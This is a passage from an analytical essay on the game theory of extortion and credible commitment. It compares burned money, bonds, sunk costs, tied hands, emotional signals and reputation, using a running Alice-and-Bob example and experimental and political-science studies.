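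Huck and Müller also tested this on 120 economics students in Berlin. In each pair, one student could commit to the larger share of a market, and the other saw a signal of that choice before responding. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of first movers who committed rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Slight noise clearly didn't destroy the value of commitment, but the stakes were more favourable than Bob's. A first mover who committed earned 4.80 marks if the other student gave way and 1.60 if not, against 3.20 in the ordinary outcome without commitment. With those payoffs, committing is worthwhile even if the other student misreads it one time in ten, whereas a single misreading costs Bob as much as ten payments.

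### Threateners who do no sums

Few kidnappers know Bayes' rule, and none can look up what share of their possible victims would refuse. Ellsberg himself concluded that successful blackmail is an art, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. Kim cites experiments that support this objection, in which people depart from Bayes' rule most when events are rare. Kim also proposes a model in which an observer who sees something very unlikely abandons her earlier belief about the other side's move. A threatener who reasons this way might heed a sign that someone is a refuser, even when refusers are too rare to justify it.

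The exact figure of 2/3 is therefore not a forecast of what any particular threatener will do. But D/(D + c) falls as c rises, so the more a threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, the weaker the sign that should be enough to deter them. People can follow this rule without calculating anything.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the same prediction in a game about predators. Thirty people looked at patterns of blue and yellow pixels and decided which to attack. Attacking a "mimic" earned a point. Attacking a "model", which stood for dangerous prey, lost a point and brought a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. Players who risked the shock were deterred by a weaker resemblance to the models, and they took longer to attack doubtful patterns. In the threat game's terms, a higher c led them to accept a poorer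 sign. The experiment was small, and earlier studies of birds and salamanders had given mixed results. Pike and Burman think this may be because the penalties in those studies were too mild.

The threshold also implies that a high rate of refusal won't stop threats that take few resources to carry out. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or steal them and threaten to publish them. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the research company Chainalysis found that only 28% of victims paid in 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed grew by 50%. Among Coveware's clients whose data had been stolen but not locked, the share that paid fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the next quarter.

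If 85% of victims refuse, a threat is still worth making as long as carrying it out costs less than about 18% of the demand, and publishing files that a gang already holds costs almost nothing. (The gang must also recover the cost of breaking in, which it bears whether or not the victim pays.) The figures fit the threshold, but attacks may have multiplied for other reasons, for example because breaking in became easier. A reputation for refusing that a firm shares with most other firms may therefore not be enough to protect it. When carrying out the threat costs almost nothing, a gang has reason to spare a firm only if the gang is almost certain that the firm will refuse.

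## Words, burned money and forfeitable bonds

Bob's simplest option is to tell Alice, "I never pay." But if she spared everyone who said this, every yielder would say it to save $1,000, so she learns nothing from hearing it. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) applies the same argument to political leaders who want an opponent to believe they will fight.

Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because it costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can still inform people whose interests agree. Two pedestrians on a narrow pavement can believe each other about which way they will step, since neither gains by lying. Alice and a refuser also both benefit if she believes him, but a yielder gains by falsely claiming that he will refuse.

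### Signals that cost something

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2, and the employer pays each worker what he expects that worker to produce. Workers can buy education, which in this example doesn't make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y*, in money and effort, but the more productive ones only *y*/2.

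Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement nets 2 − *y*\*, so he won't meet it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *y*\*/2, so he will meet it if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's experience confirms his belief that educated workers produce more. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer wants. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would choose the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

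The education in this example is a waste, and it can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are the same size and nobody can signal, every worker earns 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones have less than 1.5 left after paying for their education.

### Burning money

Bob could try something similar by burning money in front of Alice before she decides whether to threaten him. Burning a dollar costs a refuser and a yielder the same, so Spence's assumption fails. But if Alice spares people who burn the money and threatens everyone else, burning it saves a refuser H ($10,000) and a yielder only D ($1,000). Each will burn any sum smaller than what it saves them, so the sum must lie between D and H to separate the types.

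This signal works, but it leaves Bob no richer than a yielder who pays. He has to burn at least the $1,000 that Alice would have demanded, because a yielder would burn up to that much to avoid paying her. The same is true for any other amount. Burning the money in front of two threateners at once doesn't help either, because a yielder who expects to pay both of them would burn up to $2,000.

Refusers do worse if they burn less. Suppose they burn only $500. If Alice spared everyone who did so, all the yielders would copy them. In the stable outcome, out of every 100 targets, the 20 refusers and 10 of the 80 yielders burn the money, and Alice threatens half of these 30. A yielder who burns $500 then has an even chance of losing another $1,000, so he loses $1,000 on average, the same as if he had burned nothing. A refuser has an even chance of losing another $10,000, so he loses $5,500 on average.

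Burning $1,000 is much better than losing $10,000 if Bob can't help being a refuser, but burned money gives him no reason to become a refuser if he can choose his policy. Burning money can even do the kind of harm that Spence described. Suppose 80% of targets are refusers. Without signals, Alice threatens nobody, because a random target is too likely to refuse. If she comes to expect refusers to burn money, she will threaten anyone who doesn't. Every refuser then burns $1,000 and every yielder pays $1,000, although nobody lost anything before.

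Bob would do better with a signal that satisfies Spence's assumption. If some act cost refusers $300 and yielders $1,200, refusers could perform it, but yielders wouldn't find it worth copying. Refusers would then lose $300 and yielders $1,000.

### A bond that Bob loses if he pays

A bond goes further, because it costs a refuser nothing. Suppose Bob signs a contract under which he owes his neighbour $9,500 if he ever pays a threatener. A refuser never pays, so he never owes the money. If a yielder signs and Alice then threatens him, he refuses, because paying her would cost him $10,500 in total and refusing would cost him $10,000. In general, a bond of size K makes a yielder refuse when K is greater than H − D, which is $9,000 for Bob.

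A large enough bond makes Bob a refuser, whereas burned money can show only that he already is one. Alice therefore doesn't need to know whether he was a refuser before he signed, and yielders can copy the signal without making it less reliable. If every yielder signs such a contract, Alice has to leave them all alone, because they will all refuse.

A smaller bond has much less effect. If Bob's contract were for $4,000, a yielder who signed it would still pay when threatened, and would lose $5,000 in total. Alice can't spare everyone who signs, or all the yielders would sign and pay nothing. She has to threaten one signer in five, so that a yielder loses $1,000 on average whether he signs or not. Refusers who sign then lose $2,000 on average. Their loss falls as the bond grows, and with a $9,000 bond it equals the $1,000 that yielders lose. Above $9,000, every signer refuses when threatened,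 so Alice has no reason to threaten any of them.

The $9,000 figure assumes that Alice is certain to press her button. If Bob thought there was only an even chance, refusing would cost him $5,000 on average, and a bond of just over $4,000 would be enough to make him refuse. The figure also assumes that she demands $1,000. If she learned of the $9,500 contract, she could demand $400 instead. Paying would then cost Bob $9,900, which is better than losing $10,000. The bond has to be as large as the harm to protect him against small demands as well.

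That may be hard to arrange. Alice's button destroys everything Bob has, so part of the bond must come from somewhere else, such as his future wages. If she threatened to kill him, he would have to stake something he valued as much as his life.

Bob must also be unable to get out of the bond. Once Alice has threatened him, he could offer his neighbour $500 to tear up the contract. The neighbour would gain by accepting, since he gets nothing if Bob refuses to pay Alice. If Alice foresees this deal, the bond won't deter her. The bond's holder must therefore be someone who can't or won't bargain. A state that bans ransom payments imposes something like a bond on everyone, and a commitment written in code may leave no one to bargain with.

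Bob might also pay in secret, and Alice would gladly help him hide it. If only half of such payments were discovered, the bond would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

International relations scholars usually call these two methods sinking costs and tying hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared them in a model of a crisis between two states. One state, the defender, holds a prize that the other, the challenger, may try to take. Each knows how much it values the prize but not how much the other does. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge. If challenged, the defender either fights or backs down. Fighting does some damage to both sides, and the defender wins with a fixed probability.

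The defender corresponds to Bob, the challenger to Alice, and fighting to refusing. A defender that sinks costs, for example by mobilising troops, spends money it can't recover whatever happens next. A defender that ties its hands loses something only if it backs down when challenged. Fearon's main example of tying hands is audience costs, the damage a leader suffers at home for failing to carry out a public threat or promise.

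Fearon found that leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never spend money or stake their reputation and then back down. With sunk costs, the defender spends more than the prize is worth to any state that would back down, so the challenger can infer that the defender will fight. With tied hands, a defender who has staked enough prefers fighting to backing down.

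Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the probability of war, as judged before anyone has sent a signal. This may be because sunk costs, like burned money, are lost even when they deter the challenger, whereas a leader with tied hands, like someone who has posted a bond, loses nothing if no challenge comes. But tied hands, unlike sunk costs, give a defender a new reason to fight, so one who would otherwise have backed down may end up at war with an equally determined challenger. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused.

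Fearon points out that bluffing does occur in real crises, and that the model doesn't explain why the reasoning that rules it out sometimes fails.

### Spending that changes what happens next

Mobilising troops is the standard example of a sunk cost, but it also ties a state's hands. The state pays for it whether or not war comes, and mobilising improves its chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Slantchev suggests that military exercises far from the likely battlefield might count as pure sunk costs, but struggles to find other examples.

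In Slantchev's model, one state holds some territory and another, the challenger, may demand it. Each decides how many forces to mobilise, which determines the odds of victory. The holder doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. A challenger that values it little doesn't mobilise, while one that values it highly mobilises so many troops that the holder gives way. War occurs when the challenger's valuation is in between. By then, both sides may have mobilised enough to be willing to fight but not enough to make the other give up, so they go to war even though neither is uncertain about the other any longer. In the published version, Slantchev (2005) adds that bluffing can occur in equilibrium when a military move has both effects, unlike in the models with only one. This may be part of the answer to Fearon's puzzle.

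The doctoral dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* disputes the view that sunk costs are inferior to tying hands. In its model, a state that mobilises also insures itself against the failure of deterrence, because it will be stronger if war comes. Mobilising can therefore be the better choice.

Bob could spend money in the same way. Suppose he pays $300 for a safe that Alice's button can't reach and puts $9,000 in it. He has $700 left outside, so refusing her demand would cost him $700 and paying would cost $1,000. He will now refuse, and if Alice knows about the safe, she won't demand $1,000. Bob has spent less than a third of what he would have had to burn. (She could still demand $600, though, and he would pay.)

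### Four kinds of cost and how people respond to them

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two methods are half of a larger set. The signaller may bear the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the signaller does when challenged. Bob's version of each would look like this:

| | Bob bears the cost whatever he does | The cost depends on what he does |
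|---|---|---|
| He pays now | Sunk cost: he burns money | Reducible cost: he hands over a deposit and gets it back only if he refuses a threat |
| He pays later | Instalment cost: he takes on monthly payments that he can't cancel | Tied hands: he posts a bond that he loses if he pays a threatener |

Maintaining a nuclear base abroad is an instalment cost. Quek estimates that a NATO base costs about $260 million a year to run. A state incurs reducible costs when it prepares for a war in ways that would reduce the war's costs. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received this report just before he decided to propose a settlement. But he learned at the same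 time that American forces had gone on high alert and that an invasion of Cuba seemed close, so we can't tell how much the hospital report influenced him.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. Quek converted the answers into a score from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

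| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs all made the threat clearly more believable than no cost did. The difference for instalment costs was small enough to be due to chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. Scores were slightly lower at cost 2, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal might reveal weak resolve, but these drops could also be due to chance.

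The four scores in the left-hand column should be about equal, because a cost of zero is the same whatever kind of cost it is, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording about tied hands made a threat with no cost seem more credible than a threat backed by the highest sunk cost. Comparing scores within a row is therefore safer than comparing them between rows. The results also call for caution because the respondents had nothing at stake and were judging unnamed countries.

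Reducible costs had the steepest effect on belief, but they would be a poor choice for Bob. The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that a fully recoverable cost is free if the other side challenges and the signaller fights, but not if the signal deters the challenge. Bob would get his deposit back only if Alice threatened him, so he would lose it whenever it deterred her. The deposit would also have to exceed $1,000 to keep yielders from copying it, so it would be no cheaper than burning money.

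An earlier experiment by Quek used games that gave players incentives to choose well. Players whom Quek had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but players who saw this signal were no more likely to give way than those who didn't. Costless threats worked more often than the theory predicts, deterring 51% of the people who received them in an online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT. Some threateners might therefore believe Bob if he simply says that he never pays, although a professional kidnapper who has heard this from many victims is less likely to.

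Politicians seem to respond to costly signals much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made a country seem more resolved. But the politicians differed widely in how much they believed the signals. Their foreign policy views explained these differences better than their military or political experience did. Bob's bond may therefore convince one threatener but not another, even if both have read the contract.

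### Why states keep their hands free

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands, even if it works better than sinking costs. They fear that it will drag them into a war they would rather have stayed out of. They are more willing to sink costs, which makes a commitment more credible but leaves them free to back out.

Reiter's evidence comes mainly from the Cold War. Every alliance since 1945 has included flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Reiter finds no case of a state deliberately creating a risk of accidental war to frighten an opponent. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, which many have called a doomsday machine, did not allow a computer to start a nuclear war.

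Studies disagree about how much audience costs matter. Quek cites Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* instead fits a model to monthly records of military disputes between 1993 and 2007. It estimates that in 81% of the pairings it covers, raising a country's audience costs would make that country more likely to start a dispute, because having its hands tied helps it stand firm. This estimate depends on the model being right, whereas Trachtenberg looked for the mechanism in the history of each crisis. The estimate also implies that tied hands can help the side that starts a dispute, so Alice might post a bond too.

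Reiter argues that states avoid some methods of tying their hands because backing down really would become impossible or very damaging. Reiter doesn't claim that tying hands fails to deter. Like any policy of refusing, Bob's bond is worth having only if the chance that Alice threatens him anyway is below D/H, or one in ten. For a state that risks nuclear war over a piece of territory, D/H is far smaller, and even a slight chance that deterrence will fail may be too high.

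A treaty with a loophole is like a small bond, because it makes backing down more embarrassing without ruling it out. A challenger who reads the treaty can see this. Reiter accepts that states sometimes tie their hands, but thinks they do so rarely and as loosely as they can. American leaders mostly believed that their alliances left them a choice. President Johnson was an exception in 1964, when he thought an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam.

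## Signs that are hard to fake: emotion and visible madness

To post a bond, Bob needs a contract and a neighbour who won't renegotiate it. A bad temper could serve the same purpose without either. If paying Alice would leave Bob furious and humiliated for years, he may prefer to lose his $10,000. If his temper shows in his face, Alice may notice it before she makes her demand.

The economist Robert Frank built a theory on this idea. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked which tastes would serve people best when they need to commit themselves to something they will later regret. One of his examples is blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage when other people are deciding whom to trust. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a review of Frank's later book, explains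 that anger works similarly. It drives people to punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so, and anyone who knows this about them is less likely to cheat them. Frank's people have this desire by nature, while MacIntosh's Bob had to acquire it on purpose.

### How honest people and cheats coexist

Frank's model is about promises. People pair up for a one-time joint venture. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes the model's honest people as never cheating a partner, even when nobody could punish them, and its dishonest people as always cheating. Each person's emotions show in outward signs such as posture, breathing and facial expression. These signs are imperfect, and honest people have to use up resources to study them.

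As an invented example, suppose two honest people who work together earn $4 each, and two cheats who work together earn $2 each. When a cheat works with an honest person, the cheat earns $6 and the honest person earns nothing. An honest person can pay $1 to inspect people closely enough to be sure of finding an honest partner.

An honest person who inspects therefore earns $3. One who accepts the first partner earns, on average, $4 times the share of people who are honest, which is more than $3 only if over three quarters of people are honest.

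If fewer than three quarters of people are honest, honest people inspect and pair up with each other. They earn $3, while the cheats are left with other cheats and earn $2, so honesty spreads. If more than three quarters are honest, honest people stop inspecting, because it isn't worth the dollar it costs. When 90% of people are honest, for example, an honest person earns $3.60 on average and a cheat earns $5.60, so cheating spreads. Both effects push the honest share back towards three quarters, so neither type dies out.

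If inspecting cost $1.50, the population would settle at 62.5% honest people. If it cost more than $2, honest people who inspected would earn less than cheats, and honesty would disappear. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* also describes the opposite extreme, a world where every cheat is born with a D on the forehead. Inspection would then be free, and the cheats would die out.

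### Whether honest people survive when they are rare

Inspection in this example is always accurate. With imperfect signs, it is less clear that honest people survive. Their survival depends largely on how many of them there are to begin with. Joseph Harrington published a comment on this question, and Frank (1989) published a reply.

Suppose 90% of honest people and 10% of cheats show some sign, and people can pair up for free with others who match them on it. If half the population is honest, 90% of those who show the sign are honest, and honest people earn $3.28 on average while cheats earn $2.72. But if only 1% of the population is honest, 9 honest people and 99 cheats out of every 1,000 people show the sign, so an honest person who relies on it will usually end up with a cheat. Honest people earn about 30 cents on average and cheats about $2, so honesty dies out. To spread from such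 a small start, honest people would need a sign that almost no cheat shows.

Refusers have a further problem when they are rare, because Alice decides whether to inspect. If 20% of targets are refusers, she earns $700 on average by threatening everybody. If she could tell the types apart, she would threaten only the yielders and earn $800, so inspecting a target is worth at most $100 to her. If only 2% are refusers, it is worth at most $10. Alice therefore looks less carefully as refusers become rarer, whereas Frank's honest people are saved by looking more carefully as cheats become more common. A few hot-tempered people among many yielders need a sign that Alice can't help noticing.

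### Keeping the face without the temper

Frank's model offers what biologists call a "green beard" explanation. A green beard is a visible mark that comes with a tendency to help others who have the same mark. A mutant could keep the beard and stop helping. It would receive help without giving any, and its descendants would take over. Koliofotis points out that Frank's model includes honest people with the sign and cheats without it, but leaves out cheats with the sign.

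Koliofotis thinks Frank's book contains a better answer, and calls it the red-beard explanation. In this account, an emotion such as sympathy causes both the behaviour and the expression. A mutation that removed the sympathy would also remove the expression, so a cheat couldn't keep the expression without the sympathy. Frank suggests that such emotions first evolved to help people control their impulses. The visible signs came later, and observers gradually learned what they meant.

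One objection is that the brain might produce the behaviour and the expression separately, and natural selection could then change one without changing the other. Koliofotis replies that evolution usually modifies existing parts, so the two mechanisms probably share some of them.

This argument works less well against actors than against mutants, because a yielder who doesn't feel anger can still learn to look angry. Collins doubts that people lose very much by faking an emotion, and notes that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Koliofotis also requires only that people with the emotion look different on average from people without it. Bob needs much more than that, since he is better off refusing only if Alice threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as yielders.

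Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found a gap of this sort in the laboratory. Their subjects predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated on condition that others did. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players. Frank (2005) responded in the same journal issue. He holds that economists may assume an unselfish taste only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hold people back in competition for resources. A taste for refusing threats would have to meet the same standard.

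Strangers can apparently tell something about a person's temper from a photograph. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) photographed people who were about to play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Observers then saw pairs of photographs, each showing one person who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. They picked out the person who had rejected about 55% of the time, which is 10% better than random guessing. Such a guess raises the odds that someone is a refuser by a factor of about 1.2. With 20% refusers, Alice needs a factor of more than 8. Looking at Bob's face won't give her enough evidence, though she might do better if she knew him well.

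### Anger that gives force to words

Anger might also explain how a mere announcement could commit the person who makes it. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) had strangers play a game for money. In one version, player 1 can share or grab. Sharing gives player 1 $7 and player 2 $13. If player 1 grabs, player 2 can accept, which gives player 1 $17 and player 2 $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Player 2 is in roughly Bob's position, since grabbing is like making a demand, accepting is like paying, and punishing is like refusing at one's own expense.

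A player 2 who cares only about money will accept the $3, whatever he said beforehand. In the model that Dufwenberg and colleagues use, however, player 2 becomes frustrated if the best he can still get is less than he expected, and his frustration equals the difference. The more frustrated he is, the more he minds each dollar player 1 receives.

Suppose player 2 expected player 1 to share. After a grab, the best he can get is $3 instead of $13, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt the other player. Punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected player 1 to grab, he isn't frustrated, and he takes the $3 however large θ is.

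Player 2 can therefore make the threat "if you grab, I will punish" true by stating it. If he thinks player 1 believes him, he expects $13. A grab then makes him angrier than if he had said nothing, so he may carry out the threat.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this on 294 people at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds, each with a random partner. In half the sessions, player 2 could send player 1 a short message. Accepting was worth between $1 and $5 to player 2, depending on the round. In some rounds, player 1 had to grab twice before player 2 could respond.

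Player 1 shared in 41% of rounds without messages and 58% with them. Just over half of the messages threatened punishment. In the rounds with a single grab, threats did better than other messages:

| Message from player 2 | Player 1 shares | Player 2 punishes if player 1 grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to punish | 66% | 43% |
| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

The last column doesn't prove that threatening made people readier to punish, because players chose their own messages. Players who told the researchers they were willing to punish unfair offers also sent more threats, so a threat may partly have revealed that the sender was already willing to punish. Comparing sessions with messages to sessions without them avoids this problem, and player 2 punished about 30% of grabs in both. Dufwenberg and colleagues warn that this comparison can also mislead, because the sessions may differ in which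 players faced a grab. They therefore also asked everybody about their plans and expectations before player 1 moved.

In the single-grab rounds, the average probability that player 2 planned to punish was 38% without messages and 45% with them. Player 1's estimate of that probability rose much more, from 41%, which was close to the truth, to 60%, which was too high. So messages may have strengthened player 2's resolve a little, but they mostly raised player 1's expectation of punishment.

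Player 2 also acted on anger less often when doing so cost more. In the single-grab rounds without messages, player 2 punished 65% of grabs when accepting was worth $1, but only 8% when it was worth $5. Once Alice has threatened Bob, refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying. The experiment shows that some people will give up a few dollars in anger, which is weak evidence that Bob would give up everything he owns.

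### The robber and the drug

When refusing could lead to terrible harm, a target may need something stronger than a temper. In an example that Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a robber tells a man to unlock his safe and threatens to start killing the man's children if he refuses. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber might kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

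The robber can't get the safe open by threatening a man in this state, so he has reason to leave quickly. He also has less reason to kill anyone, since the man is in no condition to call the police.

In Parfit's final version, the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Parfit added this detail to answer Gauthier, who had objected that the man's crazy acts were rational because they convinced the robber. If the robber already knows about the drug, the acts don't convince him of anything new and only do harm.

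The detail also matters for the man's safety. If the robber saw only the raving, he would have to consider that the man might be sane and pretending in order to protect his safe, and he might hurt a child to find out. Even a man who would give in to threats can fake raving, but taking the real drug would make him unable to give in. The robber also has to recognise the drug, since a sugar pill would look much the same. If the man took it in secret, the robber might start killing before he realised that threats had become useless.

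The drug protects the man differently from a policy of refusing. Someone who refuses still understands the threat, so a threatener may hope that a worse threat would change his mind. The drugged man can't respond to incentives at all, so the robber gains nothing by making the threat worse. Nor does he gain by reducing his demand, although a smaller demand could defeat Bob's bond.

But the same condition makes the man ignore warnings and good offers, and makes him dangerous to his own children. He can accept this because the drug wears off. And the drug protects him only if the robber needs his cooperation. If his wife knew the combination, the robber could threaten her instead.

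### Leaders who seem mad

In politics, it is usually the threatener who tries to look mad. Ellsberg listed real or apparent irrationality as a way to make a threat believable. President Richard Nixon later hoped North Vietnam would think him capable of anything, a strategy he called the madman theory.

The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested the madman theory in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. The reputation made leaders worse at general deterrence, which means discouraging others from challenging them. During a crisis, it sometimes hurt them too, but could help under certain conditions. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus argues that a leader who seems to have extreme preferences about one issue is in a better position than one who seems irrational about everything.

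Part of the trouble may be that a threatener has to offer some assurance as well as a threat. Giving in to someone who might attack anyway achieves little, and a leader who seems mad can't easily make a credible promise to stop. Bob doesn't have this problem, because Alice can leave him alone without any promise from him.

However, Bob wants general deterrence, and McManus found that a reputation for madness harmed it. Other people may avoid someone who seems mad, or attack him before he can attack them. Bob would do better to seem unreasonable only about paying threateners.

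## Track records and declared policies of never paying

If Bob has refused threats before, Alice may expect him to refuse again. His record seems more convincing than a claim that he will refuse, because he lost something each time he refused. But the economist Reinhard Selten published an argument in 1978 that such a record should not convince anyone.

Selten imagined a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can share the market with the newcomer or cut its prices until both lose money. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

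Suppose ten threateners approach Bob, one each year. He has a fresh $10,000 every time, and each threatener knows what he did before. Everyone also knows that he cares only about money and that there will be exactly ten threats. In the tenth year he has no future threateners to deter, so he pays. The ninth threatener can foresee this. Refusing her wouldn't change what happens in the tenth year, so he pays her too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth threatener, and so on back to the first. This result is known as the chain-store paradox, after a version in which a chain store faces a series of new rivals. As Milgrom and Roberts point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), even a rival who had watched the chain fight every earlier newcomer would still expect it to give way.

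### A small chance of stubbornness

The argument works only if everyone is certain that Bob would rather pay than refuse, and certain that everyone else is certain of it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) dropped this assumption. In its model, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain actually prefers fighting. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the rivals suspect instead that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Either kind of chain corresponds to a refuser. A yielder is a target who would pay if this were the only threat he ever faced, but who may refuse now to hide this from later threateners.

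Kreps and Wilson use these payoffs:

| What happens | Challenger gets | Yielder gets |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | *a* |
| Challenge, and the target gives way | *b* | 0 |
| Challenge, and the target fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Here *b* is between 0 and 1, and *a* is greater than 1. A challenger who considers only her own encounter will go ahead if the chance of a fight is below *b*. For Alice, *b* is D/(D + c), or 2/3, which is the same threshold as in the single-threat game.

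The current challenger stays out if the probability that the target is a refuser is above *b* to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of challengers left, including her. She challenges him if the probability is below that. Once a target gives way, he shows that he is a yielder, and every later challenger takes advantage of him.

Suppose that *b* is 1/2 and that challengers initially think there is a 10% chance that the target is a refuser. If nobody has challenged him yet, this is what each challenger would face:

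| Challengers left | *b* to the power *n* | Chance that a yielder would fight | Overall chance of a fight | What the challenger does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 100% | 100% | Stays out |
| 4 | 6% | 78% | 80% | Stays out |
| 3 | 13% | 33% | 40% | Challenges |

When more than five challengers are left, even a yielder would be certain to fight, so they stay out. In a sequence of a hundred, the first 97 leave the target alone, although they think he is probably a yielder. Even if challengers think there is only one chance in a thousand that the target is a refuser, they stay out as long as at least ten of them are left.

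Even if every threatener knows that Bob is a yielder, he still has a reputation to protect as long as each is unsure whether the others know it, and he may refuse for that reason. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with this observation.

### What a past refusal proves

A past refusal is weaker evidence when yielders imitate refusers. With five or more challengers left in the example, a yielder fights as reliably as a refuser does, so the probability that a target who fights is a refuser stays at 10%. With three left, a yielder fights only a third of the time, so a fight triples the odds that the target is a refuser and raises the probability to 25%.

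A threatener wants to know what Bob will do next, so his record can deter her even if it doesn't show whether he is a yielder. The early challengers stay out because both types would fight them. But a yielder refuses only to deter later threats, so a long record of refusals doesn't show how he will respond when refusing wouldn't deter any. His record should worry a threatener much less if she knows that she is the last, or that nobody will find out how he answers her.

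In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single payment destroys a target's reputation for refusing. They admit that they made reputation this fragile, and they suggest that the fragility is part of what makes it powerful. A target who could pay once and keep his reputation would have less reason to refuse.

### What a refusal costs Bob

The condition that *a* is greater than 1 means that avoiding one challenge is worth more to the target than a fight costs him. This is false for Bob, because avoiding a threat saves him the $1,000 he would have paid, while refusing one costs him $9,000 more than paying. His *a* on Kreps and Wilson's scale is D/(H − D), or 1/9. This is one of Baumann's three ratios, and Kreps and Wilson's condition holds in the cases where Baumann expects extortion to work badly anyway. Bob's *a* would be above 1 if Alice's button destroyed, say, $1,500 instead of $10,000. Refusing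 would then cost only $500 more than paying, and Bob would recover that by avoiding one later demand.

With the original button, a refusal is worthwhile only if it prevents more than nine later demands. Kreps and Wilson note that reputation can still work when *a* is below 1, if there are enough challengers to come. But if each threat has more than a one in ten chance of being the last Bob faces, he can expect fewer than nine more. A yielder would then do better to pay, even if one refusal deterred every later threat.

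A good record resembles the bond that Bob could post with his neighbour, since he loses it if he ever pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a target can raise this stake by announcing publicly that she will never give in, because she would then lose credibility by paying. As with the bond, the stake has to exceed $9,000. Unlike the bond, though, a record loses value as fewer threats remain.

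### Sugar refiners and students

Firms seem to consider the cost before they fight. In *Predation and its rate of return*, Genesove and Mullin studied the American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry around 1900. After two waves of competitors entered the market, the company started price wars in which it sold sugar at a loss. Genesove and Mullin found that it did so only when this cost it relatively little. The price wars strengthened its reputation for fighting. Their clearest effect was to let the company buy new and small rivals more cheaply, and they may also have discouraged others from building refineries.

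Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game in a laboratory. One player, the monopolist, met a different challenger in each of eight periods. Monopolists who would have earned more from any single encounter by giving way often fought all the early challengers. They did this even when the experimenters had not included any monopolists who gained from fighting, which is the situation in Selten's argument. Perhaps the players already suspected each other of stubbornness. People evidently build reputations by fighting, but the results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

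### When both sides may be obstinate

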